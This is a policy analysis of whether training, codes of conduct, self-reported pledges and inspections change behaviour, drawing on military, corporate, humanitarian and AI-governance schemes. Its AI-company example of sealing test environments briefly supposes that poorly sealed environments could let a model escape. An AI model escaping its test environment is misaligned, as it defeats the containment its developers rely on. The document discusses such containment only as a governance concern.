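The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, and other organisations train hundreds of thousands of soldiers and fighters every year, but few researchers have measured the results. Andrew Bell, a researcher at the ICRC, surveyed 1,126 trainee US Army officers in three programmes that teach the same rules and values with very different intensity. He classed the training in the law of war and military ethics at the US Military Academy at West Point, a four-year programme, as intensive because of the hours devoted to it. He classed the training as light in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains students part-time at civilian universities, and in the three-month Officer Candidate School.

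In Bell's dilemmas, trainees had to choose between gaining a military advantage, protecting their own soldiers and protecting civilians. In one, they rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that they would risk the safety of members of their unit to limit civilian deaths. Some trainees answered at the start of their programme and others at the end.

At the beginning, trainees in all three programmes were ambivalent or put their own soldiers first. Those finishing ROTC and Officer Candidate School answered in much the same way, but those finishing at West Point put civilians ahead even of their own unit. Bell also surveyed civilian students, whose views did not change between the beginning and end of university, so age and education alone probably don't explain the shift. Even the light programmes moved trainees towards restraint when the choice was easier and they had to weigh civilians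 against a military objective rather than their comrades' lives.

But the trainees chose their programme, and people who choose four years at West Point may be readier to absorb its values. Their similar answers at the start reduce this concern but don't remove it, because people with the same opinion can differ in how easily they change it. Cadets who disliked the values may also have left before the final survey. And West Point differs from ROTC in far more than its hours of legal instruction, since its cadets live inside a military institution the whole time. Bell's *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* (2022), the peer-reviewed article on West Point and ROTC, therefore treats its subject as the socialisation of officers, which is broader than the effect of a course.

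Bell then asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led them. West Point graduates enforced the law of war more often than officers from the other programmes. They also seemed to put more emphasis on ethical values and on protecting civilians, but these two differences were not statistically significant and may be due to chance. Bell found no significant difference in how officers enforced other rules, which suggests that West Point graduates were not simply stricter about everything. However, the survey was too small to confirm two of the three differences he expected, so it could easily have missed a difference here too.

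The strongest relationship was between what leaders said and how veterans described their unit's conduct. Veterans who said their leader had told them that protecting civilians was right, or part of "who we are as American soldiers", were much more likely to say that their unit had prioritised civilians. This held after Bell controlled for discipline, enemy threat, time under fire, population density, morale and year of deployment. But both answers are the same veteran's recollections rather than counts of civilians harmed, and someone who is proud of a unit will tend to speak well of both its leader and its conduct.

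*The Roots of Restraint in War*, a 2018 ICRC study by Terry and McQuinn, describes an earlier conference paper by Bell that used conflict data from Iraq and Afghanistan. Bell found that units whose officers had more intensive training in restraint committed less violence against civilians, even after controlling for the officers' ability as combat leaders. Nobody assigned officers to units or districts at random, so this finding is only suggestive. Together with the surveys, it makes a reasonable case that long, immersive training affects conduct, but it offers little support for short courses.

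More training can also backfire. The United States teaches foreign soldiers both to respect human rights and to obey civilian authorities. In *Soldiers' Dilemma*, Joyce (2022) gave soldiers in the Armed Forces of Liberia scenarios in which these two norms conflicted. The soldiers put loyalty to their unit, the military and its shared goals first, especially those with more American training. Joyce could not assign past training at random, so the training may not have caused this. But any course that brings people together for months also builds loyalty among them, which can work against the rules it is meant to teach.

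### Formal rules and the opinion of comrades

The ICRC long concentrated on making the law of war known. After a 2004 study, *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, it pressed armed forces to write the law into their doctrine, orders, training and punishments. The study also advised it to present the law as a legal and political matter and to leave morality out, because fighters follow orders and their group, and because moral values shift with the reasons for a war.

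Terry and McQuinn kept the advice on orders and punishment but rejected the advice on morality. They drew partly on Bell's surveys and interviews with 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 members of the Philippine army. In one experiment, soldiers had to advise their commander on whether to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some received no further information. Others read that the unit's legal officer thought the attack unlawful, that most of the unit thought it unethical, or both. Among Australian officers, support for the attack fell most when they read both. Ordinary soldiers reacted less than officers to both the legal officer's opinion and their comrades' opinion.

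Another experiment set the share of comrades who opposed an attack at 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Soldiers in both armies favoured restraint more as the share grew, but the rise from 50 to 75 per cent had less effect than the rise from 25 to 50. If that holds outside a questionnaire, a trainer could achieve most of the effect by persuading half of a team. These experiments are better evidence of cause than Bell's comparison of officer programmes, because the soldiers differed only in what they had read. But they measured opinions about an imaginary attack, so they provide evidence only as far as the third link of the chain.

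Soldiers learned most from a mixture of briefings, discussion, case studies and field exercises. They preferred instructors who had faced the dilemmas themselves, and generally rated military lawyers without combat experience poorly. But junior soldiers in the Philippines rated civilian lawyers from the ICRC highly, so instructors can apparently be credible without combat experience. For junior soldiers, the example set by the corporals and sergeants just above them mattered most.

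During a week-long exercise at Australia's Royal Military College, instructors deprived cadets of sleep and food and then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many went along, though they would presumably have passed a written test on the rules the week before. When the instructors later played anonymised recordings in class, the cadets were shocked and said the experience had taught them more than any other.

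A soldier's comrades can also undermine the rules. Official bodies investigated hazing and other abuse in the Australian military eleven times between 1971 and 2009, and new cases kept appearing. An inquiry published in 2020 found credible information that members of Australia's special forces had unlawfully killed prisoners or civilians in 23 incidents in Afghanistan. It found no suggestion that those involved had believed their conduct was legal, so more lessons on the law would hardly have helped.

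Terry and McQuinn distinguish people who follow a rule because they expect a reward or punishment, people who follow it to fit in with their group, and people who follow it because it has become part of who they are. People of the third kind will probably follow the rule even when nobody is watching. In the surveys, soldiers said that informal norms and "army values" influenced them more than the threat of punishment under military law, though that threat influenced them strongly too. People may underrate how much punishment affects them, since it is more flattering to say you act from honour. The ICRC, which commissioned the study, also trains soldiers and so has an interest in finding that training works. But its summary of a later report by Bell acknowledges that concern for one's own soldiers and for military advantage works against what the training teaches.

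### Company codes and ethics training

Companies are a closer comparison to AI developers than armies are, and the research on company codes is more extensive but weaker. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 empirical studies. It classed 35 per cent as finding codes effective, 16 per cent as finding a weak positive relationship, 33 per cent as finding no significant relationship and 14 per cent as mixed. One study found that codes could be counterproductive.

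The results are split partly because the researchers worked so differently. Some asked whether a code reduced fraud and others whether it improved the company's reputation. Samples ranged from students in a classroom to hundreds of companies, and 61 per cent of the studies relied on what people thought was happening in practice. Only five used laboratory experiments. In one of these, Hegarty and Sims had 165 business students decide whether to pay kickbacks. Students who received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour made fewer unethical decisions than those whose letter did not mention ethics. When Marnburg gave ethical dilemmas to employees of Norwegian companies with and without codes, the two groups answered alike.

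Counting studies doesn't show how large the effect is, and a study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. If codes never had any effect, and every study used the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about two clearly positive results in 79, but Kaptein and Schwartz list 28. Some of the excess may arise because journals favour positive results, or because employees who think well of their employer report both a good code and good behaviour. The most likely explanation is that some codes work and many don't.

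*Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) examined five factors besides the existence of a code: its content, how often the company communicates it, how well it does so, and how far senior managers and local managers make it part of daily work. All of these together explained 32 per cent of the variation in observed unethical behaviour, while the existence of a code alone explained very little. Some codes even became counterproductive. The correlation does not prove that better communication or more committed managers caused the good behaviour, since managers may also find it easier to support a code in a workplace where few people break it.

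*From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009), the earlier working version, describes several relevant studies. A survey of 302 senior financial executives linked training programmes on company codes to more ethical decisions, but a study of salespeople found no significant effect from how well they understood their code. In an experiment with business students, codes seemed to work only if they came with sanctions. Other researchers found that people with specific targets were more likely to behave unethically than people told to do their best, especially if the targets had money attached, as a release date with a bonus does.

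### What carries over to AI companies

No AI company is likely to put its engineers through anything like four years at West Point. A half-day course is much closer to the light programmes, which barely changed trainees' views when their comrades' safety was at stake. But even light training changed trainees' views when protecting civilians meant sacrificing only a military objective. Engineers face a choice more like this one, since sealing a test environment may delay the project by a day but doesn't endanger their colleagues. A short course may therefore do more for engineers than it did for soldiers, provided that their team leaders don't treat the delay as letting the team down. The military evidence on leaders and comrades probably applies to AI companies better than the evidence on hours of instruction, because business research has produced similar findings.

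AI companies can also measure conduct more easily than armies can, because a computer can record whether an engineer sealed a test environment, while few people can observe a patrol in a war zone. A company could randomly assign half its teams to train in spring and half in autumn, then inspect both halves in summer. Inspectors would need to check about 118 environments from each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 70 to 85 per cent in the share properly sealed. With 50 from each, they would miss such a rise more often than not. The required number would be somewhat higher in practice, because environments built by the same team tend to resemble each other. Inspecting in the last week before a release would closely resemble the Australian test under strain.

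### Which AI pledges promise training

The main pledges on frontier models do not require signatories to teach their own staff the company's safety rules. The White House Accord, the Paris Call and the Seoul commitments contain no such duty, and the education promised in the White House commitments of 2023 is for the public. The Chinese companies promised to set up safety teams, which concerns organisation rather than training. The Accord's six signatories are to work out common standards, but they did not promise to teach these to the engineers who would have to apply them.

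The clearest training promise is in the EU AI Pact, a pledge on AI in general under which organisations prepare early for the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. In the text that the EU AI Office (2024) published that September, signatories agree to make "best efforts" on three core commitments: to adopt a strategy for governing AI, to map which of their systems the law would probably treat as high-risk, and to promote "awareness and AI literacy" among staff and others who handle AI systems for them. In promoting literacy, they are to consider people's knowledge and experience and the setting in which they use the systems. Signatories also agree to report on the results twelve months after publishing their commitments.

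"AI literacy" here means the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. This is broader and vaguer than a rule such as "seal the test environment". Employees can't break it, so an inspector couldn't check their conduct against it. A company that made its best efforts has kept the promise even if its staff learned nothing.

The published record is short. The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (December 2025) gives totals of more than 230 pledgers and 105 reports received. The other pledgers had not necessarily missed a deadline, since each organisation's twelve months run from its own start. According to the Commission, the reports showed strong progress on AI literacy, including awareness campaigns, tailored training programmes and practical guidelines for everyday use. The Commission gave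 no figures for how many employees had taken a course, passed a test or changed how they worked.

The Commission nevertheless said that all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the three commitments. Its factsheet, *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, repeats the claim. Fewer than half of the pledgers had reported, so the Commission could not have drawn that conclusion from the reports alone, unless it was counting only the organisations that had reported. A pledger could also initiate a process without holding a training course.

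The Commission has also built a repository of AI literacy practices from two surveys, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. The repository can give other companies ideas, but collecting practices does not test which ones work. The French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a trustworthy AI* (2025), on AI in the workplace, went a little further towards a common measure. It planned for a working group to propose a short list of indicators by September 2025. Companies could then assess themselves and present a combined result at the 2026 G7 summit in France.

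In any case, it is hard to credit the AI Pact for the courses. The signatories' promises last only until the relevant parts of the AI Act apply, and the Act's duty on AI literacy, Article 4, applied from 2 February 2025, about four months after the first companies signed. By the time the Commission reported on the Pact's first year, the law had for ten months required both signatories and non-signatories to take training measures.

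### The legal duty after the 2026 amendment

Article 4 originally required companies that supply AI systems or use them professionally to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this duty and having governments encourage literacy instead. The Commission used pledgers' feedback on the cost of compliance in its work on simplifying the law, but it has not said that they asked it to drop Article 4. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Parliament refused to drop the duty and proposed a softer version, which the final text follows almost word for word.

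The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has required companies since 27 July 2026 to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Its preamble says that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones in particular. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new version a binding "obligation of means", which requires companies to make an effort but does not prescribe the result.

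The amendment moved the duty from the second link in the chain, what staff know, back to the first, what the company provides. Under the German regulator's guidance, a company needs little evidence of compliance. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* says the law requires no standard course, certificate, AI officer or regular advance checks by the authorities. The regulator recommends that companies record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who took part, and that they regularly evaluate whether it met its objectives. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if harm results. A regulator may therefore not examine a company's training closely until after an accident.

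## Reports that signatories write about themselves

The European Commission learned about training courses under the AI Pact from the pledgers themselves. Most joint pledges with any follow-up depend on self-reports like these. They are cheap, and they can include information that an outsider would struggle to find. However, signatories rarely volunteer their failures, a problem that the rules of a reporting scheme can make much better or worse.

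### How the rules shape the answers

The wording of the questions probably matters most. If the organisers of a pledge ask the invented company from the first section how it trains its staff in safety, the company can write two pages about its course on sealing test environments. If they instead ask how many engineers passed a test three months after the course, and how many of the latest 50 environments an inspector found properly sealed, the company must give two numbers or leave the answers visibly blank.

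Open questions can reveal practices the organisers had not thought of. But readers can compare companies, or one company's answers from year to year, only if every company answers the same questions and the organisers do not change the questions between rounds.

Yearly reports show sooner than four-yearly ones that a signatory has stopped trying, but they take more work, and organisations that owe many reports tend to send them late or incomplete. A company also has more reason to make its report precise, rather than just well written, if it expects someone to read it closely and ask follow-up questions.

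| Scheme | Who asks | Form | How often | Who reads | What follows from silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Humanitarian Summit, 2016 | The United Nations | Online form with word limits | Yearly, for three years | UN staff, who write a summary | Nothing |
| International Conferences of the Red Cross and Red Crescent | The conference organisers | A survey at first, later an online database | Once or more between conferences, which are about four years apart | The organisers, who write an overview | Nothing |
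| Voluntary state reports on the law of war | Nobody; governments volunteer | Free | When a government chooses | Anyone interested | Nothing |
| UN Global Compact | The Compact's office | The company's own report, with a few required parts | Yearly | The public | Removal after several missed reports |
| Hiroshima Process reporting framework | The OECD, at the request of the G7 | Online questionnaire | Yearly | The OECD, which publishes and analyses the answers | No listing as a participant |

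### The World Humanitarian Summit

In May 2016, 9,000 representatives of governments, aid organisations, companies and other groups met in Istanbul and made more than 3,700 commitments on helping people affected by wars and disasters. (The UN later put the total at over 3,500.) OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, invited all 361 organisations that had recorded commitments online to report on what they had done by the end of that year. According to OCHA's *No Time to Retreat* (2017), 142 of them (39 per cent) did. These organisations had made more than 60 per cent of the recorded individual and joint commitments, so those that did not report had made fewer commitments on average.

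The number of organisations that reported rose to 152 in the second year and fell to 117 in the third and last, according to the Agenda for Humanity's *Major reports* page. If OCHA invited the same 361 organisations each time, the response rates were 42 and 32 per cent.

Such low rates leave readers knowing very little about the whole group, even if every report is true. Let *r* be the share of signatories that report and *q* the share of reporters that have made progress. The share of all signatories that have made progress then lies somewhere between

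*r* × *q* and *r* × *q* + (1 − *r*),

depending on whether none or all of the silent ones have made progress. With *r* at 0.39 and an invented *q* of 0.80, the range runs from 31 to 92 per cent.

The Grand Bargain, an agreement between donors and aid organisations that came out of the same summit, had a much higher response rate. In an early round, according to the UN information service ReliefWeb, 43 of the 52 signatories reported, and on average they described action on 40 per cent of the commitments that applied to them. If the same invented 80 per cent of those that reported had complied, the true share among all signatories would be between 66 and 83 per cent. An outside reviewer read these reports, and the signatories were a small group that relied on each other for money and cooperation, which may have made it awkward not to report. They later agreed to simplify their reporting. The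 Grand Bargain Secretariat's *Highlights of the 2024 Grand Bargain Self-Reporting Cycle* describes an online platform on which they report against fixed indicators.

OCHA acknowledged that it had not verified any of the summit reports, expected "some positive bias" in them, and had no baseline from before the summit. It also did not judge whether any organisation had kept a particular commitment. On preventing conflict, most organisations described work they had begun before making their commitments. OCHA nevertheless announced that the commitments "are driving change", though it conceded that it could not yet demonstrate better outcomes for people in crises. The commitments may be driving change, but the reports are weak evidence of it.

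### A promise to train armed groups

One of the summit's commitments closely resembles a pledge to train staff. Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that persuades armed groups to accept humanitarian rules, promised to develop training for 60 such groups and report on the outcomes, according to its entry on the Agenda for Humanity website.

In its report for 2017, Geneva Call said it had directly trained 1,298 members of 29 armed groups in six countries. The form that year included a question about how organisations were assessing whether their work led to change. Geneva Call listed several methods, including field checks and comparisons of groups before and after it engaged with them, but the report's only training figures are counts of courses and people. The report has no information on what the fighters remembered or how they behaved afterwards.

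The report does contain some figures closer to results. Geneva Call said it had contributed to the release of about 290 children by armed groups and the destruction of 2,446 stockpiled landmines in Western Sahara. These figures are more informative than attendance, partly because someone else could in principle count the mines. But Geneva Call did not say whether its courses contributed to either outcome.

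For 2018, Geneva Call reported more than 90 courses for over 2,500 members of armed groups. Training seems to have nearly doubled, but the increase is small if the 2018 figure includes courses taught by people Geneva Call had trained. In 2017, it had separately counted 58 courses that dealt with sexual violence, some of them taught by such people, and these alone reached at least 2,341 participants. The 2018 entry also omits the number of groups trained, so it doesn't show how close Geneva Call had come to 60 groups. The form no longer included the question about measuring change.

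Geneva Call disclosed more than the scheme required. It reported that some groups, particularly jihadist ones, still rejected the norms or ignored them in practice, and that insecurity and staff shortages had limited its ability to check allegations. An organisation more concerned with its image could have left this out to look better.

### Pledges at the Red Cross conferences

Nearly every government meets the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations at an international conference about every four years. The participants adopt resolutions and also make their own pledges, often about teaching or applying the law of war. At the 2011 conference they made 78 pledges supporting a four-year plan to put that law into practice and another 25 on legal protection for victims of war.

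To find out what had become of these and the other pledges, the organisers sent a questionnaire to every government and every National Society, as the Red Cross or Red Crescent organisation of a country is called. By August 2015 they had replies from 50 National Societies, about a quarter of the total, and 28 governments, about one in seven. No government in the Middle East or North Africa replied. The IFRC and ICRC's *Overview Report on the Implementation of Resolutions and Pledges* (2015) warns that most replies came from organisations and governments with greater capacity, and that the survey allows no statement about impact. (The IFRC is the federation of the National Societies.)

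After the next conference, the organisers combined online reports with interviews. The ICRC and IFRC's *Overview Report of the 32nd International Conference* (2019) describes the result as a "snapshot" that seeks to "give a human face" to the commitments. It contains personal stories and many counts of activities. For example, the United Kingdom had trained over 17,000 military and police officers on sexual violence.

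Signatories to pledges from the 2019 International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent could post updates in a public database until June 2024. They could report progress more than once, but reporting remained voluntary, and the conference's *Reporting on pledges* page makes authors responsible for the content. An administrator validates each report before it goes online, but this evidently doesn't test substance, because one published report consists of a single sentence referring the reader to a different report.

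The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's *34IC Pledging Guidelines* (2024) set a mid-2028 deadline for reports on pledges from the 2024 conference. This timetable would be too slow for AI companies. If signatories to the White House Accord first reported after four years, they would do so in September 2030, by which time they would have replaced the models they had when they signed, probably several times.

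### Governments that report without a duty to

The Geneva Conventions do not require governments to report regularly on how they teach the law of war. During negotiations on the First Protocol of 1977, the ICRC proposed such a report every four years, but states rejected the idea. A later proposal for regular meetings of states, with national reports, led to talks that ended in March 2019 without establishing the meetings.

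At least twelve governments have published voluntary reports anyway since 2019, including those of Germany, Poland, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In *Resolution 1*, the 2024 conference welcomed the growing number of reports. Each government chooses what to include. Costa Rica, which has no army, devoted about half of its report to its diplomacy. A scholar criticised Canada's report as too positive about the country's record.

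These reports nevertheless provide the best evidence that self-reporting can lead to action. In their 2023 report, Italian officials identified military training and manuals as areas for further work, and the Ministry of Defence then set up a group to write a new manual. In Switzerland, work on the 2024 report led a national committee to adopt new action plans. Both governments had volunteered to report, though, so they were probably more willing than most to act on their findings.

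States often fail to report even when a treaty requires them to. Parties to the 1954 Hague Convention, which protects cultural property in war, must report every four years, but only 27 per cent did for 2013–16. The rate rose to 45 per cent for 2017–20, after UNESCO introduced a revised online questionnaire and a model report, although growing interest in the convention may also have helped. About half of the parties to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines report in a typical year.

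UNESCO's experience also shows how hard it is to find a suitable reviewer for these reports. A later protocol to the Hague Convention lets a committee of twelve governments comment on reports and ask for clarification, but the committee has almost never done so. The exception came in 2017, when Azerbaijan questioned the report of Armenia, its opponent in the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh. The two countries argued and the committee took no action. AI companies might have the same difficulty if they reviewed each other's reports, since a company has an interest in finding fault with its rivals but also in keeping quiet about problems it shares with them.

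### Removal for silence in the UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. To join, a company sends a letter from its chief executive. It must then publish a yearly progress report, which nobody at the Compact verifies. At first, a company could go four years without reporting before the Compact removed it; in 2009 the Compact shortened this to two years.

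The Compact penalized companies for failing to report but not for poor conduct, so it gave members little reason to change anything beyond writing a report. Its review for 2008 described a survey of 40 large companies, whose reports covered commitments and management systems more than performance.

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm*, examined whether joining the UN Global Compact improved companies' conduct. "Bluewashing" refers to companies using an association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to improve their image. The study followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, of which 42 joined the Compact, and compared how members changed after joining with how other companies changed over the same years. Graders of the White House commitments had no such comparison.

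Berliner and Prakash measured conduct using scores from a commercial rating firm, whose analysts recorded "strengths" and "concerns" for each company. Strengths included recycling programmes and human rights policies, while concerns included hazardous waste and serious labour disputes in the supply chain. Berliner and Prakash argue that companies can acquire strengths at little cost, whereas removing a concern usually means changing how the business works. Earlier research supports this argument, at least on the environment, because it found that concerns were associated with actual pollution and strengths were not.

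After joining, members gained about 1.5 standard deviations more strengths than other companies did, but also about 0.7 standard deviations more concerns. They appeared to improve where it cost little and get worse where improving cost a lot. Since most companies scored zero on both measures, a single new concern can move a company a long way on this scale. Berliner and Prakash also analysed plain counts, still comparing each company with itself. Members then had about 18 per cent more concerns, just short of statistical significance, and the difference in strengths was no longer significant.

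Membership may also attract attention from campaigners and analysts, who then find problems that already existed. Berliner and Prakash tried to correct for this, but the model they used to do so could not account for lasting differences between individual companies. Their results are good evidence that joining did not make American companies better on expensive matters. The evidence that it made them worse is weaker and rests on 42 members.

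Thrall (2021) found a more favourable effect. Members of the Compact became more likely to respond openly when campaigners accused them of human rights abuses. Open responses have some value because critics can check them, but they are still companies' statements about themselves.

### The Hiroshima Process reporting framework

AI developers have a similar scheme. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, called the Hiroshima Process code. The next year it asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find ways to monitor whether organisations apply the code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and launched it in February 2025.

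Organisations answer questions, many of them open-ended, about how they identify, evaluate and manage risks. The OECD publishes the answers, which nobody verifies. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations must attest that their information is true to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD may ask for additional submissions between the yearly reports. A listing on the OECD's website is neither an endorsement nor a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, but a hurried customer could easily mistake it for one.

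Ten large companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised in advance to take part in the first round of reporting. The OECD initially published 19 reports, and the round's total later reached 25, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of the reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025).

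Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the press release on the OECD's analysis, said that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate them. The analysis is useful as a survey of what developers say they do, since its evidence came from the self-descriptions of 20 organisations that had chosen to report. One round of answers can show a trend only if readers trust each organisation's account of its past.

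The Mexican university UDLAP published a summary of proposals for later rounds that identifies much the same problems. The proposals include tighter guidance on open-ended questions, more comparable answers, and more openness about auditing, so that readers can tell what organisations have done from what they intend to do.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, with a simpler form and separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications on them or use them. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it. The OECD's list (2026) includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. It does not include Anthropic, which reported in the first round, or Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though any of them could still submit a report. The scheme may therefore double in size while covering fewer companies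 that build frontier models. The OECD's next analysis will cover reports received by 1 September 2026.

### What makes a self-report worth having

Supporters of self-reports argue that people take more responsibility for a promise when they have to account for it themselves. The Italian and Swiss cases support this, but the effect depends on who writes the report. A company that must state how many of its test environments are properly sealed needs someone in engineering to count them, whereas its communications department can describe an "approach to safe testing" without checking any of them.

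Self-reports can also provide a baseline for measuring later change, but only if the questions stay the same. Between Geneva Call's two reports, UN officials dropped the question about measuring change. The OECD restructured its questionnaire after a single round, which will make the first two rounds hard to compare. Organisers could reasonably improve their forms while keeping five or ten questions identical from year to year.

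The strongest argument for self-written reports is that other people can later hold a company to what it published, but this requires statements specific enough to be false. "We have robust procedures for test environments" commits a company to almost nothing. If a company writes that its engineers had properly sealed 47 of 50 environments by 1 June, any of those engineers can say that the number was 35, and an auditor can ask for the inspection records.

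But a company has little reason to be so specific while its rivals are vague. If it truthfully reports 35 out of 50, it admits that three in ten environments could let a model out, and it will look worse than a rival that claims "industry-leading safeguards" and gives no figures. Without verification, candid companies will notice this and become vaguer too. Requiring every company to report the same measurements removes part of the disadvantage, but companies may then invent results unless the organisers check some reports at random and penalise false figures.

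The six signatories of the White House Accord are to announce roadmaps by 31 December 2026. These will be self-reports about the future, so the signatories will face the same choice between description and numbers. If each company picks its own headings, readers won't be able to compare the six documents. If the roadmaps gave a date for each control and named a test of whether it works, the external auditors would have something to check in 2027.

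## Inspections that armed groups accept when they sign

An outsider can check a self-report only with access to the evidence, and most organisations decide whether to grant access when somebody asks, by which time they may have something to hide. Since 2000, dozens of armed groups have agreed in advance to inspections, as part of a pledge to give up landmines. Geneva Call, the Swiss organisation that trains such groups in the law of war, wrote the pledge and carries out the inspections.

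### What an armed group signs

Only states can join treaties such as the Geneva Conventions or the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines (mines that explode when a person steps on or comes near them). The law of war binds armed groups too, but states wrote it without them. *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011) points out that a group may not feel bound by rules it neither proposed nor accepted. This was a serious gap in the mine ban, since armed groups used anti-personnel mines in at least 28 countries between 1999 and 2009. Over the same period, 21 governments allegedly used them.

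Geneva Call grew out of the international campaign behind the Ottawa Convention. It offers armed groups a document of their own, the Deed of Commitment. A group's leaders usually sign it in the room in Geneva's City Hall where states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and the canton of Geneva keeps the signed copy. Four of the deed's articles matter most here:

- Article 1 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of any device that a person can set off by presence, proximity or contact, including home-made ones.
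- Article 3 requires the group to supply reports and to allow "field visits and inspections in all areas where anti-personnel mines may be present".
- Article 4 requires the group to enforce the ban through orders, training, dissemination and discipline.
- Article 7 allows Geneva Call to publish whether the group has complied.

An armed group that signs a Deed of Commitment cannot negotiate the wording. According to Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?*, the group must have a chain of command that carries orders to every level and must give Geneva Call's staff unimpeded access to its territory. After signing, the group follows a plan that sets an exact date for each measure, such as issuing an order or completing a course.

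Under Article 3, once a group has signed, Geneva Call decides when to send inspectors and needs no further permission from the group. Refusing them is a breach. Few organisations give this kind of consent, though many promise to train people. Governments have mostly avoided such arrangements. The Geneva Conventions' procedure for investigating alleged breaches dates from 1929 and depends on the warring parties' consent, and no one had used it when Bongard and Somer wrote. By February 2012, 150 states had joined the UN Convention against Torture, but only 62 had joined the protocol that lets inspectors regularly visit places of detention.

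### Self-reports, outside sources and field visits

Geneva Call checks armed groups' compliance in three ways. Bongard and Somer cover its record up to February 2012, by which time 41 groups from ten countries and territories had signed its deed banning anti-personnel mines.

The first check is self-reporting, which 38 of the 41 signatories (93 per cent) had done. The other three had dissolved soon after signing. Since 2004 Geneva Call has had a standard form with questions about stockpiles, possible breaches and enforcement. But the deed sets no format or timetable, and Geneva Call also accepted emails, conversations and speeches at meetings, so the 93 per cent includes any group that had reported something at some point. Some groups reported thoroughly, while others would not say exactly how many mines they had.

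Geneva Call compares these reports with information from governments, journalists, mine-clearance organisations and the researchers of Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners. Most allegations come from these outside sources. But local journalists often failed to report what kind of device had exploded or what had set it off, which can determine whether there was a breach, and some aid organisations stayed silent to protect their informants or their own access. Geneva Call had asked six signatories to explain allegations, and all six replied, four after an internal investigation.

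Field visits are the main check. Geneva Call had visited 29 of the 41 signatories, and no signatory had refused a visit. Of the other twelve, seven had dissolved soon after signing, and governments had kept Geneva Call from visiting the remaining five. Most visits were routine, for example to run a course or watch a group destroy its mines, and on some of them Geneva Call did not see the weapons stores. Only three visits were made specifically to investigate an allegation, so the number of groups that had undergone anything like verification was well below 29.

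### States under the mine-ban treaty

The deed copies most of the Ottawa Convention's obligations, so the two make a useful comparison. The figures again run to early 2012.

| | Deed of Commitment | Ottawa Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Members that owed reports | 41 armed groups | 156 states |
| Reporting duty | No fixed timetable | First report within 180 days, then an update every year |
| Reporting record | 93% had reported | 99% had filed a first report; 54–79% filed the yearly updates |
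| Who can send inspectors | Geneva Call | A majority of member states, by vote |
| Inspections after an allegation | Three | None |
| Deadline for destroying stockpiles | None | Four years |

The states did slightly better with their first reports than the armed groups, which reached 93 per cent. This comparison is fairer than one with the states' 54–79 per cent, because the states had to meet a deadline every year.

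States accept different inspections from armed groups. Under Article 8 of the Mine Ban Convention, a state that suspects another of a violation must first ask it for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. If it gets no satisfactory answer within 28 days, it can take the matter to a meeting of member states, which can vote to send a fact-finding mission. No state had formally begun this procedure, despite credible allegations that several members had used or transferred mines. States preferred informal talks, and two reportedly ran their own investigations into alleged mine use.

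Bongard and Somer quote the arms-control researcher Trevor Findlay, who argued that any request for a mission, however reasonable, is bound to look politically inflammatory because the convention has no routine inspections. Geneva Call's staff visited most signatories anyway, so one more visit was less accusatory.

### Puntland: an inspection that found no breach

Puntland, a self-governing region in north-east Somalia, signed the deed in 2002. In November 2006, UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Somalia reported that Ethiopia had sent Puntland's authorities 180 anti-personnel mines and 340 mines of an unspecified type. Puntland was preparing for war with the Islamic Courts Union, which controlled most of southern and central Somalia. A transfer of anti-personnel mines would have broken both Puntland's commitment under the deed and the Ottawa Convention, which Ethiopia had joined.

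Both governments denied the report. Geneva Call asked the UN experts for their sources and got no reply, and other organisations working in Somalia could neither confirm nor disprove the transfer. In July 2007 Geneva Call sent a team that included an ammunition specialist. The commander of Puntland's forces let the team inspect weapons stores in several of the camps the UN experts had named. In the town of Galkayo, the team found twelve anti-vehicle mines and a large amount of unsafe ammunition, but nothing the deed banned. In Garowe, it found 48 anti-personnel mines that the authorities had declared in 2004. Geneva Call concluded that there was no evidence of a breach.

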